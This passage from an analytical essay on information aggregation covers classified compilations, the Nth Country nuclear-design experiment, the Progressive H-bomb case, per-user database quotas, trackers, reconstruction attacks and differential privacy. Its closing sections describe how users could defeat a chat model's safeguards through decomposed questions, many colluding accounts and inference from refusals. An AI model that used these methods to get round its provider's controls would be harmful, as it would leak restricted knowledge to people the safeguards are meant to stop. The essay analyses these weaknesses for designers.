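The Defense Department disagreed with Quist. Under its 1982 regulation, a compilation of unclassified items should normally be unclassified, but it could be classified in unusual circumstances if the combination provided "an added factor". Supporters of this view argued that some facts become apparent only when the items are seen together. In 1956, the department's own Coolidge Committee, made up of a former assistant secretary of defense and four retired senior officers, had cited the classification of such compilations as an "attempt to do the impossible".

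One dispute concerned the *Technical Abstract Bulletin*, an index of technical reports prepared for the department. Most of the reports were unclassified, and staff had reworded the titles of the others so that every title was unclassified. The department published the index openly for several years, then began marking it Confidential because it believed the titles together revealed trends in defence research. A man named Florence requested the July 1974 index under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

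In *Florence v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge June Green (1976) ordered the department to release every unclassified entry in its index, because the act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material. The department then released the whole index. The outcome favours Quist's rule, but Green did not endorse the rule, because she did not decide whether the department had been right to classify the index.

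A later case involved something close to knowledge decomposition. A newspaper reporter asked the Army for its resource ratings of all 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. The trial court pointed out that different people could each ask for one unit's ratings. The Army replied that it would have uncovered such an attempt "at a very early stage" and would have refused those requests too.

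In 1982 an appeals court sided with the Army, largely because judges defer to an agency's reading of its own rules. By then the Army had rewritten its regulation to make the ratings of a single unit Confidential. This was the keystone remedy, and it meant the Army no longer had to detect whether 168 strangers were working together.

Judges have also upheld secrecy where the compiler added information. In 1978 a court let the National Security Council, which advises the president, withhold a dated list of its study and decision memoranda, including the unclassified titles. The dates would have shown foreign analysts when particular issues worried the government. The court left open the possibility of releasing the unclassified titles in scrambled order.

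Quist's argument depends on an adversary being able to obtain the unclassified items, which isn't always possible. When the *Technical Abstract Bulletin* came before an appeals court in 1987, the judges accepted that a compilation could be classified but sent the case back for more facts, including whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available at public libraries. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked that year for a new power to withhold "controlled unclassified information" from the public. Classifying a collection can slow an adversary down if the government controls every copy of the parts, but it achieves much less once the parts are in a library.

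### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, tested whether published literature would substantially help a country without nuclear weapons build them. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified records, has published most of what is known about the project.

The laboratory began the project in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon using only open sources. They needed security clearances because American law treats such a design as secret from the moment someone creates it, but they had to avoid all contact with classified information. They could get unclassified technical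 help and have calculations run on the laboratory's computers.

A committee of laboratory staff supervised the physicists and communicated with them only in writing, because the managers feared that the physicists would see a surprised expression and realize they were on the right track.

The laboratory had expected the project to last a year. Dobson and Selden completed their final draft in December 1966, after three person-years of work. They then spent months briefing officials in Washington and elsewhere. Fulton (1967), in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, told State Department colleagues that the three had worked part-time and achieved a workable design. Dobson and Selden themselves did not learn that the weapon would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when they were told by James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report.

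Frank did not think that any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory was selective, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the scientists of the Second World War, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of later research. They only had to produce a design, whereas a government would also need people with practical skills that are hard to learn from documents, as well as nuclear material, which the National Security Archive regards as the biggest obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons.

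Some of the facts the physicists took from public sources may also have been secrets that had already leaked. Their report discusses "possible security leak[s]" that they found both at the laboratory and in the open literature, though censors have removed the details. Because published works may contain information that is still classified, current regulations (eCFR) require an official review of any document that draws on them.

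The Department of Energy still withholds the project's bibliography, although every work in it was unclassified. This is reasonable by Quist's own distinction, because the bibliography would show which of the very many publications on physics and explosives three capable physicists had found useful. An adversary would have to repeat much of their work to rebuild the list.

Making an adversary do that work is a recognised reason for secrecy. Quist rejects this reason for lists that take only clerical effort to compile, but accepts it for scientific data that take expertise to produce. He mentions a Manhattan Project guideline that counted 15 person-years as a substantial effort. The Livermore design took a fifth of that, though it needed people whom few countries could spare. A language model that can select and explain published work for a less skilled reader would reduce the effort further.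 If the model refused to help, the reader would still have to do some of that work, but the publications would remain available.

### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland had much less training than the Livermore physicists. He was a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with little scientific education and no security clearance. In 1978 he set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works and spent about six months reading published sources, touring weapons plants and questioning scientists and officials. He wrote up the results for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The government sued to stop publication.

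On 9 March, the court in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* issued a temporary order against publication and scheduled a hearing for a week later (Warren, 1979). The magazine maintained that everything in the article came from public sources. The government replied that some of it did not, and that it could restrict even public information if someone combined it in a way that would cause grave and immediate harm.

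On 28 March Judge Robert Warren barred publication while the case continued. He found the article contained important concepts that were not public. He added that even where the information was public, Morland had needed skill to recognise what was relevant and to ask the right questions. Warren doubted the article would serve as a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster.

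During the case, a researcher for the defence found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. The government had declassified it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with similar information by another amateur, Charles Hansen, and the government gave up the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and the magazine published the article the following month. No higher court decided whether the government can forbid someone to combine public facts.

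The case is a weaker test of what a person can assemble from public sources than the Livermore experiment was. Morland produced an explanation, not a working design. He could also try out his guesses on people who knew the answers, which the Livermore committee had taken care to prevent.

The lawsuit itself was evidence that the article was at least partly correct, because the government would hardly have sued over one that was entirely wrong. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) deals with the same danger on a smaller scale. It revised the department's rules to explain how people with access to nuclear secrets can damage national security merely by commenting on published information that is, or may be, classified.

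## Databases that remember what each user has read

Computer scientists tried to put rules about collections into a form that a database could enforce. Their standard test case was the intelligence agency's telephone directory, from which an operator will give callers single numbers.

An ordinary access rule, such as a clearance, does not depend on how many entries a user has already read. *Secure Databases* (1979) criticized even sophisticated access controls for lacking any concept of "a history of information already given out".

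### Protecting a thousand telephone numbers

In their 1996 report, Ashby and colleagues separate the directory problem from an easier one, in which the secret is a link between two facts. A company may not mind who sees its list of employees or its list of salaries, but wants to hide who earns what. The database designer can put that link in a separate table and restrict access to it. No solution this simple works for the directory, because all the entries are the same kind and the harm depends on how many of them someone collects.

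Suppose the directory has 1,000 entries, and the agency decides that any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The agency could store every entry at the higher classification. Only people cleared for the whole directory could then search it, and a reviewer would have to approve each phone number before anyone else received it. A telephone operator does much the same, and can check that the caller at least knows the employee's name and workplace. But reviewers can't keep up if there are many requests.

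The agency could instead give the higher classification to 700 entries and leave 300 open. This is the Atomic Energy Commission's solution for shipping records, and the number comes from the same formula, 1,000 − 301 + 1. The database doesn't need to record who has read what, but ordinary users can't look up any of the 700.

Restricting combinations is more flexible. Ashby and colleagues describe a directory split into ten blocks of 100, with each user allowed to open three. The number a user needs may still be in a closed block. Another method lets users search only through prepared queries, known as views, which return a few entries at a time or only totals. Ordinary views keep no record from one query to the next, so a persistent user can assemble the directory by running many queries.

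Finally, the agency could leave the directory open, log every search and look for anyone who collects an unusual number of entries. In 1996 few tools could do this automatically, so a security officer usually read the logs long after the event. A user who collected entries slowly could easily escape notice.

| Method | Most that one ordinary user can read | Most that four can read together |
|---|---|---|
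| Classify every entry higher | Only what a reviewer releases | Only what a reviewer releases to the four |
| Classify 700 entries higher | 300 | The same 300 |
| Let each user open three blocks | 300 | All 1,000 |
| Log searches and look for collectors | All 1,000, unless someone notices | All 1,000, unless someone notices |

Users gain nothing by pooling what they have read when everyone can read the same 300 entries. Letting different users open different entries makes the blocks more useful to honest users, but it also lets users defeat the blocks by pooling.

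### The Chinese Wall

Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) describes an access rule that depends entirely on what a person has already read. The rule comes from financial firms, where an analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitors. Firms call the barrier between such clients a Chinese wall.

The model arranges files in three layers. Each file concerns one company, and all the files on that company form its *dataset*. The datasets of companies that compete with one another, such as banks, form a *conflict class*, and oil companies might form another. A new user may open any dataset, but can then open no other dataset in the same conflict class. The user may still open any one dataset in each of the other classes.

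For a file o, let y(o) be its company dataset and x(o) its conflict class. User u may read file r if, for every file c that u has already read,

x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r).

In words, everything the user has read must either belong to a different conflict class from the new file or concern the same company.

Suppose a firm advises Oil Company A, Oil Company B and a bank. Anna, a new consultant there, makes these requests in order:

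| Anna's request | Companies whose files she has read | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file on Oil Company A | None | Allow |
| Read a file on the bank | Oil Company A | Allow, because the bank is in another class |
| Read a file on Oil Company B | Oil Company A, the bank | Refuse, because B competes with A |
| Read a second file on Oil Company A | Oil Company A, the bank | Allow, because it is in a dataset she has already opened |

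If Anna had started with Oil Company B, the system would have let her read B's files and refused her A's.

The read rule isn't enough by itself. Suppose her colleague Ben has read files on Oil Company B and the bank. If Anna copies something about Oil Company A into one of the bank's files, Ben can read it there, although the system would never let him open A's own files. Brewer and Nash therefore add a write rule. User u may write to file b only if the read rule allows u to read b, and u has read no file a for which

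y(a) ≠ y(b) and y(a) ≠ y₀.

Here y₀ is a dataset of sanitised information, in which the firm has disguised the companies' identities so that everyone may read it. The rule lets a user write to a company's file only if all the unsanitised information they have read concerns that company.

The write rule stops Anna from passing A's secrets to Ben through the bank's file. It also stops her from writing a report on either client, because she has read files on both. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that users could write only in the early states of the system. He proposed letting the conflicts between datasets change over time, so that the system blocks indirect leaks by adding walls.

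If a conflict class contains five companies, a firm also needs at least five people so that someone can read each dataset. Even five may be too few. Brewer and Nash imagine five analysts who each cover a different car maker but have all chosen Oil Company A, leaving nobody to advise Oil Company B.

Sandhu, in *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, notes that the policy needs labels that change, unlike the fixed ones in the usual lattice model. Brewer and Nash give the example of a manager who wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's client. The manager has to know whether the analyst has already read a competitor's files, which a list of what the analyst is allowed to read doesn't show.

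The model is a rather rigid control on aggregation. Al Khalil, Gabillon and Capolsini (2017), in *A Comprehensive View on Quantity Based Aggregation for Cadastral Databases*, point out that the limit is always one dataset per class and that the model cannot handle a dataset that belongs to several classes. For example, it could not handle the dataset of an oil company that also owned a bank.

### A quota for each user

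The directory needs a limit higher than one. Ashby and colleagues observed that full protection would require the database to track everything each user had read, a task that "has seemed insurmountable". A research design called Lock Data Views did part of this. It compared each answer with rules about collections, and consulted and updated a record of earlier answers.

Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, proposed a general method for limiting how much of a secret a database gives out. The database keeps an account for each user. Let T be the most entries that a user may have, D the number they have already received and M the number of new entries in their latest request. The database answers only if

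D + M ≤ T.

Suppose a database limits each user to 300 different entries. A user who asks for 200 has 100 left. If she then requests 80, including 30 she has already seen, the database counts only the 50 new ones, which brings her total to 250. If she next asks for 60 new entries, her total would be 310, so the database refuses the whole request. It could send her 50 of the 60, but she might then mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one.

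The method stores a description of each answer, such as "everyone in room 307", because a list of every entry each user has read would take a lot of space. It works out from these descriptions which entries are new. Equivalent descriptions have to count against the same limit. For example, if everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a quota on the staff of Building 1 must also cover searches for Division A.

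Users could defeat the first version by combining queries, as *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information* (Marks, Motro and Jajodia, 1996) showed with a ten-person directory. Suppose the protected fact is who works in room 307 of Building 1. A user asks for the names of everyone in Building 1 and receives Brown, Jones, Stevenson, Helmick and Sheets. The user then asks who works in the building's other two listed rooms, 305 and 455, and receives Stevenson, Brown and Sheets. The remaining two, Jones and Helmick, work in room 307. None of these queries counted against the quota, because the first didn't mention rooms and the others were about different rooms.

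The remedy was to count an answer against the quota whenever it contains names and might include someone in the protected group. The list for Building 1 would use up two entries of the quota for room 307. Marks and colleagues proved that, in the simple kind of database they studied, this stops a single user from getting round the limit with queries alone. But an institution that needs to publish the list for Building 1 can't count it against a quota, so it would have to protect the names of everyone in the building, including those it had been willing to give out.

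### When several users pool their entries

Marks and colleagues acknowledged that their method was still vulnerable to users working together. Four people with a quota of 300 entries each can read up to 1,200 between them, more than the whole directory contains. If they divide up the names, they can read all of it without any of them exceeding their quota.

Al Khalil and colleagues worked out how low the quota must be. If a collection has n entries and the database must stop x colluding users from completing it, each user may read at most

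k = ⌈n ÷ x⌉ − 1

entries, where the brackets mean rounding up and n is larger than x. For 1,000 entries and four colluders, k is 249, so the four can collect at most 996.

This protects only the complete book. If more than 300 entries are already sensitive, as before, the limit has to be much lower, at 300 ÷ x rounded down.

| Colluders to resist | Quota that keeps the book incomplete | Most the group can read under it | Quota that keeps the group to 300 |
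|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 300 |
| 4 | 249 | 996 | 75 |
| 10 | 99 | 990 | 30 |
| 100 | 9 | 900 | 3 |

The lower quota applies to everyone, including people who aren't colluding. Keeping ten colluders to 300 entries in total means a quota of 30 each, which is too low for an employee who needs 40. No quota works against 301 colluders, because even one entry each would take them over 300.

A database could avoid penalising everyone if it knew who was colluding. Al Khalil and colleagues first tried to track possible groups, but the number of groups grows too quickly. Among 1,000 users, there are about 41 billion possible groups of four. They set lower quotas in advance instead.

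The quota could also apply to all users jointly. Al Khalil and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind by the computer scientist Jessica Staddon. Once a large number of users have between them read all but one item in a sensitive set, nobody can read the last one. This resists collusion well, but later researchers noticed that a malicious user could read the other items to block the last one for everyone else. In a public directory, an honest user also could not tell why a number was unavailable.

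The Chinese Wall, like the lattice model, can't stop people from talking, so Anna and Ben could still pool what they know about the two oil companies. Al Khalil and colleagues remark that Brewer and Nash's model doesn't deal with collusion. But the firm employs both consultants and can dismiss them if they collude.

### Identity, missing records and outside knowledge

All these controls depend on knowing that two requests come from the same person. Brewer and Nash insist that the record must belong to the human user. If the system kept a separate record for each program a person ran, Anna could open Oil Company A's files with one program and Oil Company B's with another. Starting a new record for every session would have the same fault.

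One person with several accounts can do the same, because each account has its own quota. That person doesn't have to find accomplices or trust them to keep quiet. Al Khalil and colleagues therefore say their method is secure only with authentication strong enough to tie each account to a physical person.

The record is also incomplete. Brewer and Nash assume that a user possesses only the information they have read on the firm's computer. A consultant who advised Oil Company B at another firm would start with an empty record and could open Oil Company A's files. The record also leaves out what users learn from paper documents and conversations.

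It is also hard to choose how long to keep each user's record. If the database never clears the records, a user who reached the limit three years ago still can't look up a new number. If it clears them every month, a user with a quota of 300 can read all 1,000 entries in four months. Al Khalil and colleagues suggest releasing a few old entries from each user's record at regular intervals, which slows a user who is patiently collecting entries but doesn't stop them.

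A quota protects less when users already know some of the data. If users may know at most 300 numbers and already know 50, the database should give them only 250 more. Al Khalil and colleagues allow for this in their formula, but the administrator has to guess how much users already know on average.

Counting entries may also be the wrong measure. Ashby and colleagues discuss a list of Army units that is classified even though the information about each unit is not. If the secret is the Army's fighting strength, a list of the combat units reveals it, while a longer list of support units may reveal less. An analyst might also estimate the number of combat units from the communications units that serve them.

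Sometimes a reader needs only a few entries to infer a secret, so a quota of 300 would not stop them. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency, describes a hypothetical organisation that secretly specialises in Russian. The unclassified database lists its speciality only as "language" but gives its real telephone number. A reader can look up that number in the unclassified phone book to find people who work there, then look up their specialities in another open table.

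A refusal can itself reveal information. In *Multilateral Security*, Anderson asks whether an oil company could learn of a rival's takeover plans by asking the investment bank they share which specialists were available. A sudden drop in the number might mean that the missing specialists were working for the rival.

### Use in practice

Of these ideas, only the Chinese Wall has clearly been part of ordinary business. In Britain, the Stock Exchange's requirements for such walls had the force of law when Brewer and Nash wrote, and a firm that enforced them had a defence against some criminal charges. But according to Anderson, firms mostly relied on people to enforce the walls. At one large software consultancy, each consultant kept a CV that described past work without naming the clients. Managers were expected to hold back the CV if they suspected a conflict, clients could check it for conflicts,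 and consultants had to report any that managers and clients had missed.

Controls on the quantity of data were less developed. In 1996, Ashby and colleagues found that organisations had improvised their own, mostly administrative or physical ones such as reviewing printouts or keeping parts of the data on separate machines. Two decades later, the only work Al Khalil and colleagues knew of that addressed the directory problem directly was by Motro, Marks and Jajodia.

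Their own work was for the land register of French Polynesia. The territory wanted to let people look up the owner of a plot online, but not list all the owners in an area or all the plots belonging to one family. Until then, people had gone to an office, where they didn't have to identify themselves. A clerk decided whether to answer after considering how many plots they asked about and how often they came. Going to an office was inconvenient in a territory of 118 islands and atolls, and different clerks could reach different decisions.

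Official districts were a poor basis for a quota, because a user could learn every owner in an area that crossed a boundary without looking up every plot in either district. Al Khalil and colleagues instead grouped each plot with its neighbours and limited how many owners a user could look up in these overlapping clusters. In a cluster of five plots, a limit of two stops two colluders from learning all the owners. Many clusters were too small to protect against larger groups, since the system had to let each user see at least one plot. On the island of Maupiti, which has 960 plots, ten colluders could have learned every owner in about 91 per cent of the clusters.

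Refusals were a particular problem for the rule about families. If Bob has found several of Alice's plots and the system then refuses to name the owner of another, he can guess that it is hers too. The designers rejected false answers because people had to be able to trust an official register. They proposed also refusing requests for neighbouring plots, so that Bob couldn't tell which plot had caused the refusal.

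The land service did not want strong authentication, which it thought would discourage people from using the register. It preferred to recognise users by their internet addresses, although a user can sometimes get a new address by reconnecting a modem. Al Khalil and colleagues accepted that this method would deter only casual attackers. They built a prototype for the rule about areas, using Maupiti's map with invented owners. They did not build one for the rule about families because the register didn't record family relationships in a usable form.

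The planned service also had a deliberate way around the quota. The limit applied only to free previews of the owner's name, so a user who was refused one could still pay for the official extract.

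## Statistical databases that limit what many questions reveal

Users of a *statistical database* ask about groups of people and receive counts, totals and averages, while the owner tries to keep each person's record secret. Users never see individual entries, so a quota cannot count how many they have read. Census offices and health services have run such databases for decades. These databases resemble a chat service more closely than an intelligence agency does, because one source holds all the information and answers questions from people its owner has no reason to trust.

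### Two totals that differ by one person

An obvious rule is to refuse questions about very small groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, tested this rule on an imaginary college with 12 members, where the database refuses any question about fewer than two people. Five of the members are women:

| Name | Position | Salary | Counted among all women | Counted among women who are not computer science professors |
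|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics professor | $25,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Dodd | Computer science professor | $15,000 | Yes | No |
| Flynn | Statistics professor | $22,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Irons | Computer science student | $3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Knapp | Mathematics professor | $25,000 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | | **$90,000** | **$75,000** |

The database won't give the total salary of female computer science professors, because Dodd is the only one. But it will give both totals in the bottom row, and subtracting one from the other leaves Dodd's salary of $15,000. This is called *differencing*. A rule that checks each question separately allows both, and would still do so if the minimum group size were raised to four.

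Very large groups are as revealing as very small ones. All 12 salaries total $194,000, and the salaries of everyone except the female computer science professors total $179,000, so the difference is again $15,000. The database therefore needs a maximum group size as well as a minimum. If the minimum is two, it can answer questions only about groups of two to ten people.

Totals and averages can also narrow down a figure without revealing it exactly. Lipton and Wong (1984), in *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems*, give the example of four people whose salaries add up to 100. The two men average 19, and the two programmers, one of them a man, average 23. A reader can work out from these three figures that Dalton, the woman who isn't a programmer, earns between 16 and 54.

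### Trackers

Jan Schlörer had already shown how to get round limits on group size with a *tracker*, a permitted group that lets the user calculate the answer to a forbidden question. In the example above, the tracker is the group of women who are not computer science professors. This tracker works only for Dodd, so a user would need a different one to find someone else's salary.

Denning and colleagues found a general tracker that works for everyone in the database. Let q(C) be the total for a forbidden group C, and let T be the tracker. Then

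q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone).

Suppose T is the seven men. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. The sum of these totals, $209,000, counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the $194,000 that the whole group earns leaves Dodd's $15,000. The user can get the $194,000 by adding the totals for men and women, so every question stays within the limits.

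If the database has n people and a minimum group size of k, any group with between 2k and n − 2k members can serve as a general tracker. In the college, any group of four to eight would work. A user needs at most six questions to find any forbidden total. Trackers are also easy to guess. Schlörer calculated that often more than 99 per cent of the possible groups would work if the values in each category were equally common.

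A minimum group size above a quarter of the database rules out general trackers, but a pair of groups can serve the same purpose until the minimum exceeds a third. By then the database can answer very few queries. Denning and colleagues concluded that an owner cannot promise both complete secrecy and exact statistics about any group a user chooses.

New Zealand's health service had this problem with its national database. The database blocked questions about fewer than six patients, but a user could ask about six patients and then about the same six plus one more. According to *Multilateral Security*, the designers did not want to restrict the questions further, so they returned to need-to-know and limited access to a few specially cleared medical statisticians.

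### Checking each question against earlier ones

A database can also keep a history of questions and refuse any that would let someone isolate an individual's data by subtracting one answer from another. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) reviews several versions of this approach. The simplest refuses questions about groups that overlap too much with earlier ones. This stops trackers but makes the database useless for research, since someone who has the total for all employees could not then ask for the total for men.

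A more precise method, called the audit expert, records which totals a user could calculate from the answers so far. It refuses a question only if the answer would reveal one person's exact figure. The work of updating the record grows with the square of the number of people, so Denning and Schlörer thought it might be practical for small databases. However, the method doesn't prevent close estimates like the one for Dalton, and the questions users ask first affect which ones the database can answer later.

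Refusals can leak information here too, as they could in the land register. *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, a thesis on databases that check questions as they arrive, calls this a fundamental problem. Suppose three employees earn $60,000 in total and a user asks for the highest of their salaries. If the highest were $30,000, the database could say so, because the user still wouldn't know who earned what. Only an answer of $20,000 would reveal individual salaries, because all three would have to earn the same. So if the database refuses, the user learns that each of them earns $20,000.

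The remedy is for the database to decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. It refuses if even one answer consistent with what the user already knows would reveal a secret. It would then refuse to give the highest salary no matter what the three employees earned, so the user would learn nothing new from the refusal. Lecture slides titled *Query Auditing* call this method *simulatable* because users could predict each refusal. But the method also refuses many questions whose true answers would have been safe.

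As with quotas, none of this helps if each account has its own history, because a user with two accounts can use each to ask for one of the two totals that together expose Dodd. Checking all accounts against a single history would catch this pair, but the second question might come from an honest researcher who doesn't know about the first.

The owner can avoid keeping a history of questions by choosing the statistics in advance and giving every user the same set. Lipton and Wong describe a public system for the 1980 US census that worked this way. Its designers had calculated the totals beforehand and destroyed the tapes of individual records, so users could not ask about groups they chose themselves.

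### Approximate answers and reconstruction

A database owner can protect individual records by giving approximate answers. Dorothy Denning, who co-wrote the tracker paper, proposed in 1980 to calculate each answer from a random sample of the relevant records. Other designs rounded the answers or added random errors, known as *noise*. If the noise changes each time, a user can average most of it away by repeating the question. The database can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same question, but it then has to recognise the question when someone words it differently.

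In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding modest noise to answers fails to protect privacy even if nobody repeats a question. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database in which each person has one secret, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker knows everything else about them and asks how many people in various groups have the disease.

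Suppose a database covers 1,000 people and every answer is within 50 of the truth. An attacker who asks about every possible group can recover the secrets of at least 800 people by finding a list of secrets that fits all the answers.

A list that is wrong about more than 200 people must make the same kind of mistake about more than 100 of them, such as marking them healthy when they are ill. The attacker has asked about exactly that group. The list's count for the group differs from the true count by more than 100. Since the true count is within 50 of the database's answer, the list's count can't be, and the attacker would already have rejected the list.

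Asking about every group is impossible in practice, because 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. But Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs only about as many questions as there are people, provided the errors in the answers are well below the square root of the number of people. For a million people, that means errors well below 1,000, and many official statistics are more accurate than that.

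Cohen and colleagues report that some of them used such attacks against Diffix, a commercial system designed to protect personal data while adding less noise than the theory required. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a much larger reconstruction from its own published tables.

### Differential privacy

Reconstruction showed that the owner must limit the number and accuracy of all the answers together. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith made this a rule in 2006 with *differential privacy*. Microsoft's *Database Privacy* describes this as making a system behave in essentially the same way whether or not it includes any one individual.

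Let M be a method of answering that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Changing one person's record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) measures how much the answers may reveal about that person, and a smaller ε means better protection.

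Suppose a reader knows everyone's record except Dodd's, and thinks Dodd is equally likely to have a disease or not. The database returns the number of people who have the disease, with Laplace noise added. Because one record can change the true count by at most 1, the average error needed for ε-differential privacy is 1/ε.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest the reader's 50 per cent can rise | Average error in the count |
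|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5 per cent | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73 per cent | 1 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88 per cent | 0.5 |

An average error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 6 useless. Differential privacy therefore works best for facts about large populations.

The definition also covers differencing and outside knowledge, because it places no limit on what the reader already knows or does with the answers. Each further answer weakens the protection, though. If one answer has a limit of ε₁ and the next a limit of ε₂, the two factors multiply:

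e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The epsilons therefore add up, and the owner can treat ε as a budget. With a total budget of 1, the database can answer ten questions at 0.1 each and must then stop. When there are many questions, more refined calculations allow somewhat more of them, but the plain sum is always a safe limit.

### A budget for each account or for everyone

Suppose the owner gives each account a budget of 0.1. One account can raise the reader's 50 per cent about Dodd to no more than 52.5. Twenty colluding accounts can each ask for the same count and pool the answers. Together they have spent

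20 × 0.1 = 2,

which could raise it to 88 per cent. If each answer has fresh noise with an average error of 10, averaging the twenty answers reduces the error to about 2.5. No account has broken its limit.

A global budget covers all accounts together, so collusion gains nothing beyond it. The difficulty is dividing it up. This table compares 0.1 per account with a global budget of 2 that the owner shares out equally:

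| Number of accounts | Most they can spend together at 0.1 each | Each account's share of a global budget of 2 | Average error of one count with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.002 | 500 |

With per-account budgets, someone who opens 1,000 accounts can learn almost anything about Dodd. The global budget prevents this, but the same person can use up most of it and leave honest researchers with answers too inaccurate to be useful.

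Colluding users gain less if they all want the same statistic. The database can add noise once and give everyone the same result, so the privacy loss is 0.1 however many people read it. If the operator trusts some analysts more than others, the database can give the most trusted a fairly accurate figure and add more noise to that figure for everyone else. Pooling the figures then reveals no more than the most accurate one does alone. Neither method helps when users ask different questions, because each question uses part of the privacy budget.

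### The 2020 US census

A census can use a global budget because the Bureau decides in advance what to publish and everybody reads the same tables. After its 2018 reconstruction, the Bureau adopted a slightly looser version of differential privacy for the 2020 census. It set a total ε of 19.61 for the files that states use to draw electoral districts, and published each state's total population without noise.

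That budget is very large by the standards of the theory. It allows one person's record to change the odds of a result by a factor of e^19.61, or more than 300 million. Defenders reply that this is a worst case, in which an attacker combines every table and already knows nearly everything else. The Bureau spread the budget over many tables and levels of geography, so any single figure for a city block received little of it. The protection in practice is probably much better than the total suggests, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

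Most of the public criticism was that the Bureau had added too much noise. Demographers and local officials objected to errors in the counts for small places, and some blocks in the published data have children but no adults. Alabama sued in 2021, arguing that it was entitled to accurate figures for redrawing its districts, but a federal court declined to stop the Bureau.

The Bureau had raised the budget from the 12.2 used in an earlier trial after users complained about accuracy. It also pointed out that errors in individual blocks tend to cancel when people combine blocks into districts. Earlier censuses were distorted too, because the Bureau swapped some households between areas to protect their privacy. It kept the rate of swapping secret, so users couldn't tell how large the errors were.

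Other critics doubted that the 2018 reconstruction had shown a serious danger. They argued that many of its matches could have been luck, because the age and race of someone in a block are often easy to guess. The Bureau answered that the method also worked on people unlike their neighbours, for whom guessing works poorly. This is the more relevant test, because disclosure could harm those people most.

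In June 2026 the Trump administration banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise to protect privacy, as Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. The ban was expected to reduce the number of statistics published. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warned of cuts to the American Community Survey, a large annual survey on which health researchers rely. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reported that Census officials conceded the rule would make some data impossible to publish. Denning and colleagues had described this choice in 1979. An agency that must protect people but may not blur its answers has to give fewer answers.

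### A model's general knowledge

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, describe the purpose of a private database as letting analysts learn about a population while protecting the individuals in it. Someone using knowledge decomposition is after the kind of knowledge that such a database is built to release. In the bakery example, the stranger wants a recipe rather than one baker's record. A company could train a model with differential privacy so that no single document had much influence, but the model would still learn the right oven temperature if thousands of documents gave it.

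Adding noise to the answers doesn't help much here either. A researcher can work with a count of 50,000 that is off by 10, but an oven temperature that is off by 60 degrees will ruin a baker's bread. If the model gave each account a different wrong temperature, scattered around the right one, the stranger could ask from many accounts and take the average. Giving every account the same wrong temperature would prevent this, but it would also mislead every honest baker.

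A global budget would also run out for everyone. Suppose a provider allowed 1,000 answers about the parts of the recipe before closing the subject. Honest bakers on a popular service might use them up in a day, and a malicious user could do so deliberately. Renewing the budget every month would only slow a patient user, as with quotas. The Census Bureau can use its budget once on a fixed set of tables, but people use a chat service because it answers questions nobody planned for.

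Counting answers would be a poor measure of the danger in any case. The first accurate answer about the oven temperature gives the stranger all of part C, and the next 999 add nothing. Because a fact like this can't be released in small amounts, the provider can only give it to everyone who asks or withhold it from everyone, which is the choice the Atomic Energy Commission faced with its shipping records.

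The lesson about refusals does apply to models. Suppose a chat service corrects a stranger who suggests a wrong temperature but refuses to comment on the right one. The stranger can learn the right temperature by trying one after another until the service refuses. To avoid this leak, the service would have to refuse every question about the temperature, including those that contain wrong guesses. The managers at Livermore communicated with their physicists only in writing for much the same reason.

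## Language models questioned in separate sessions

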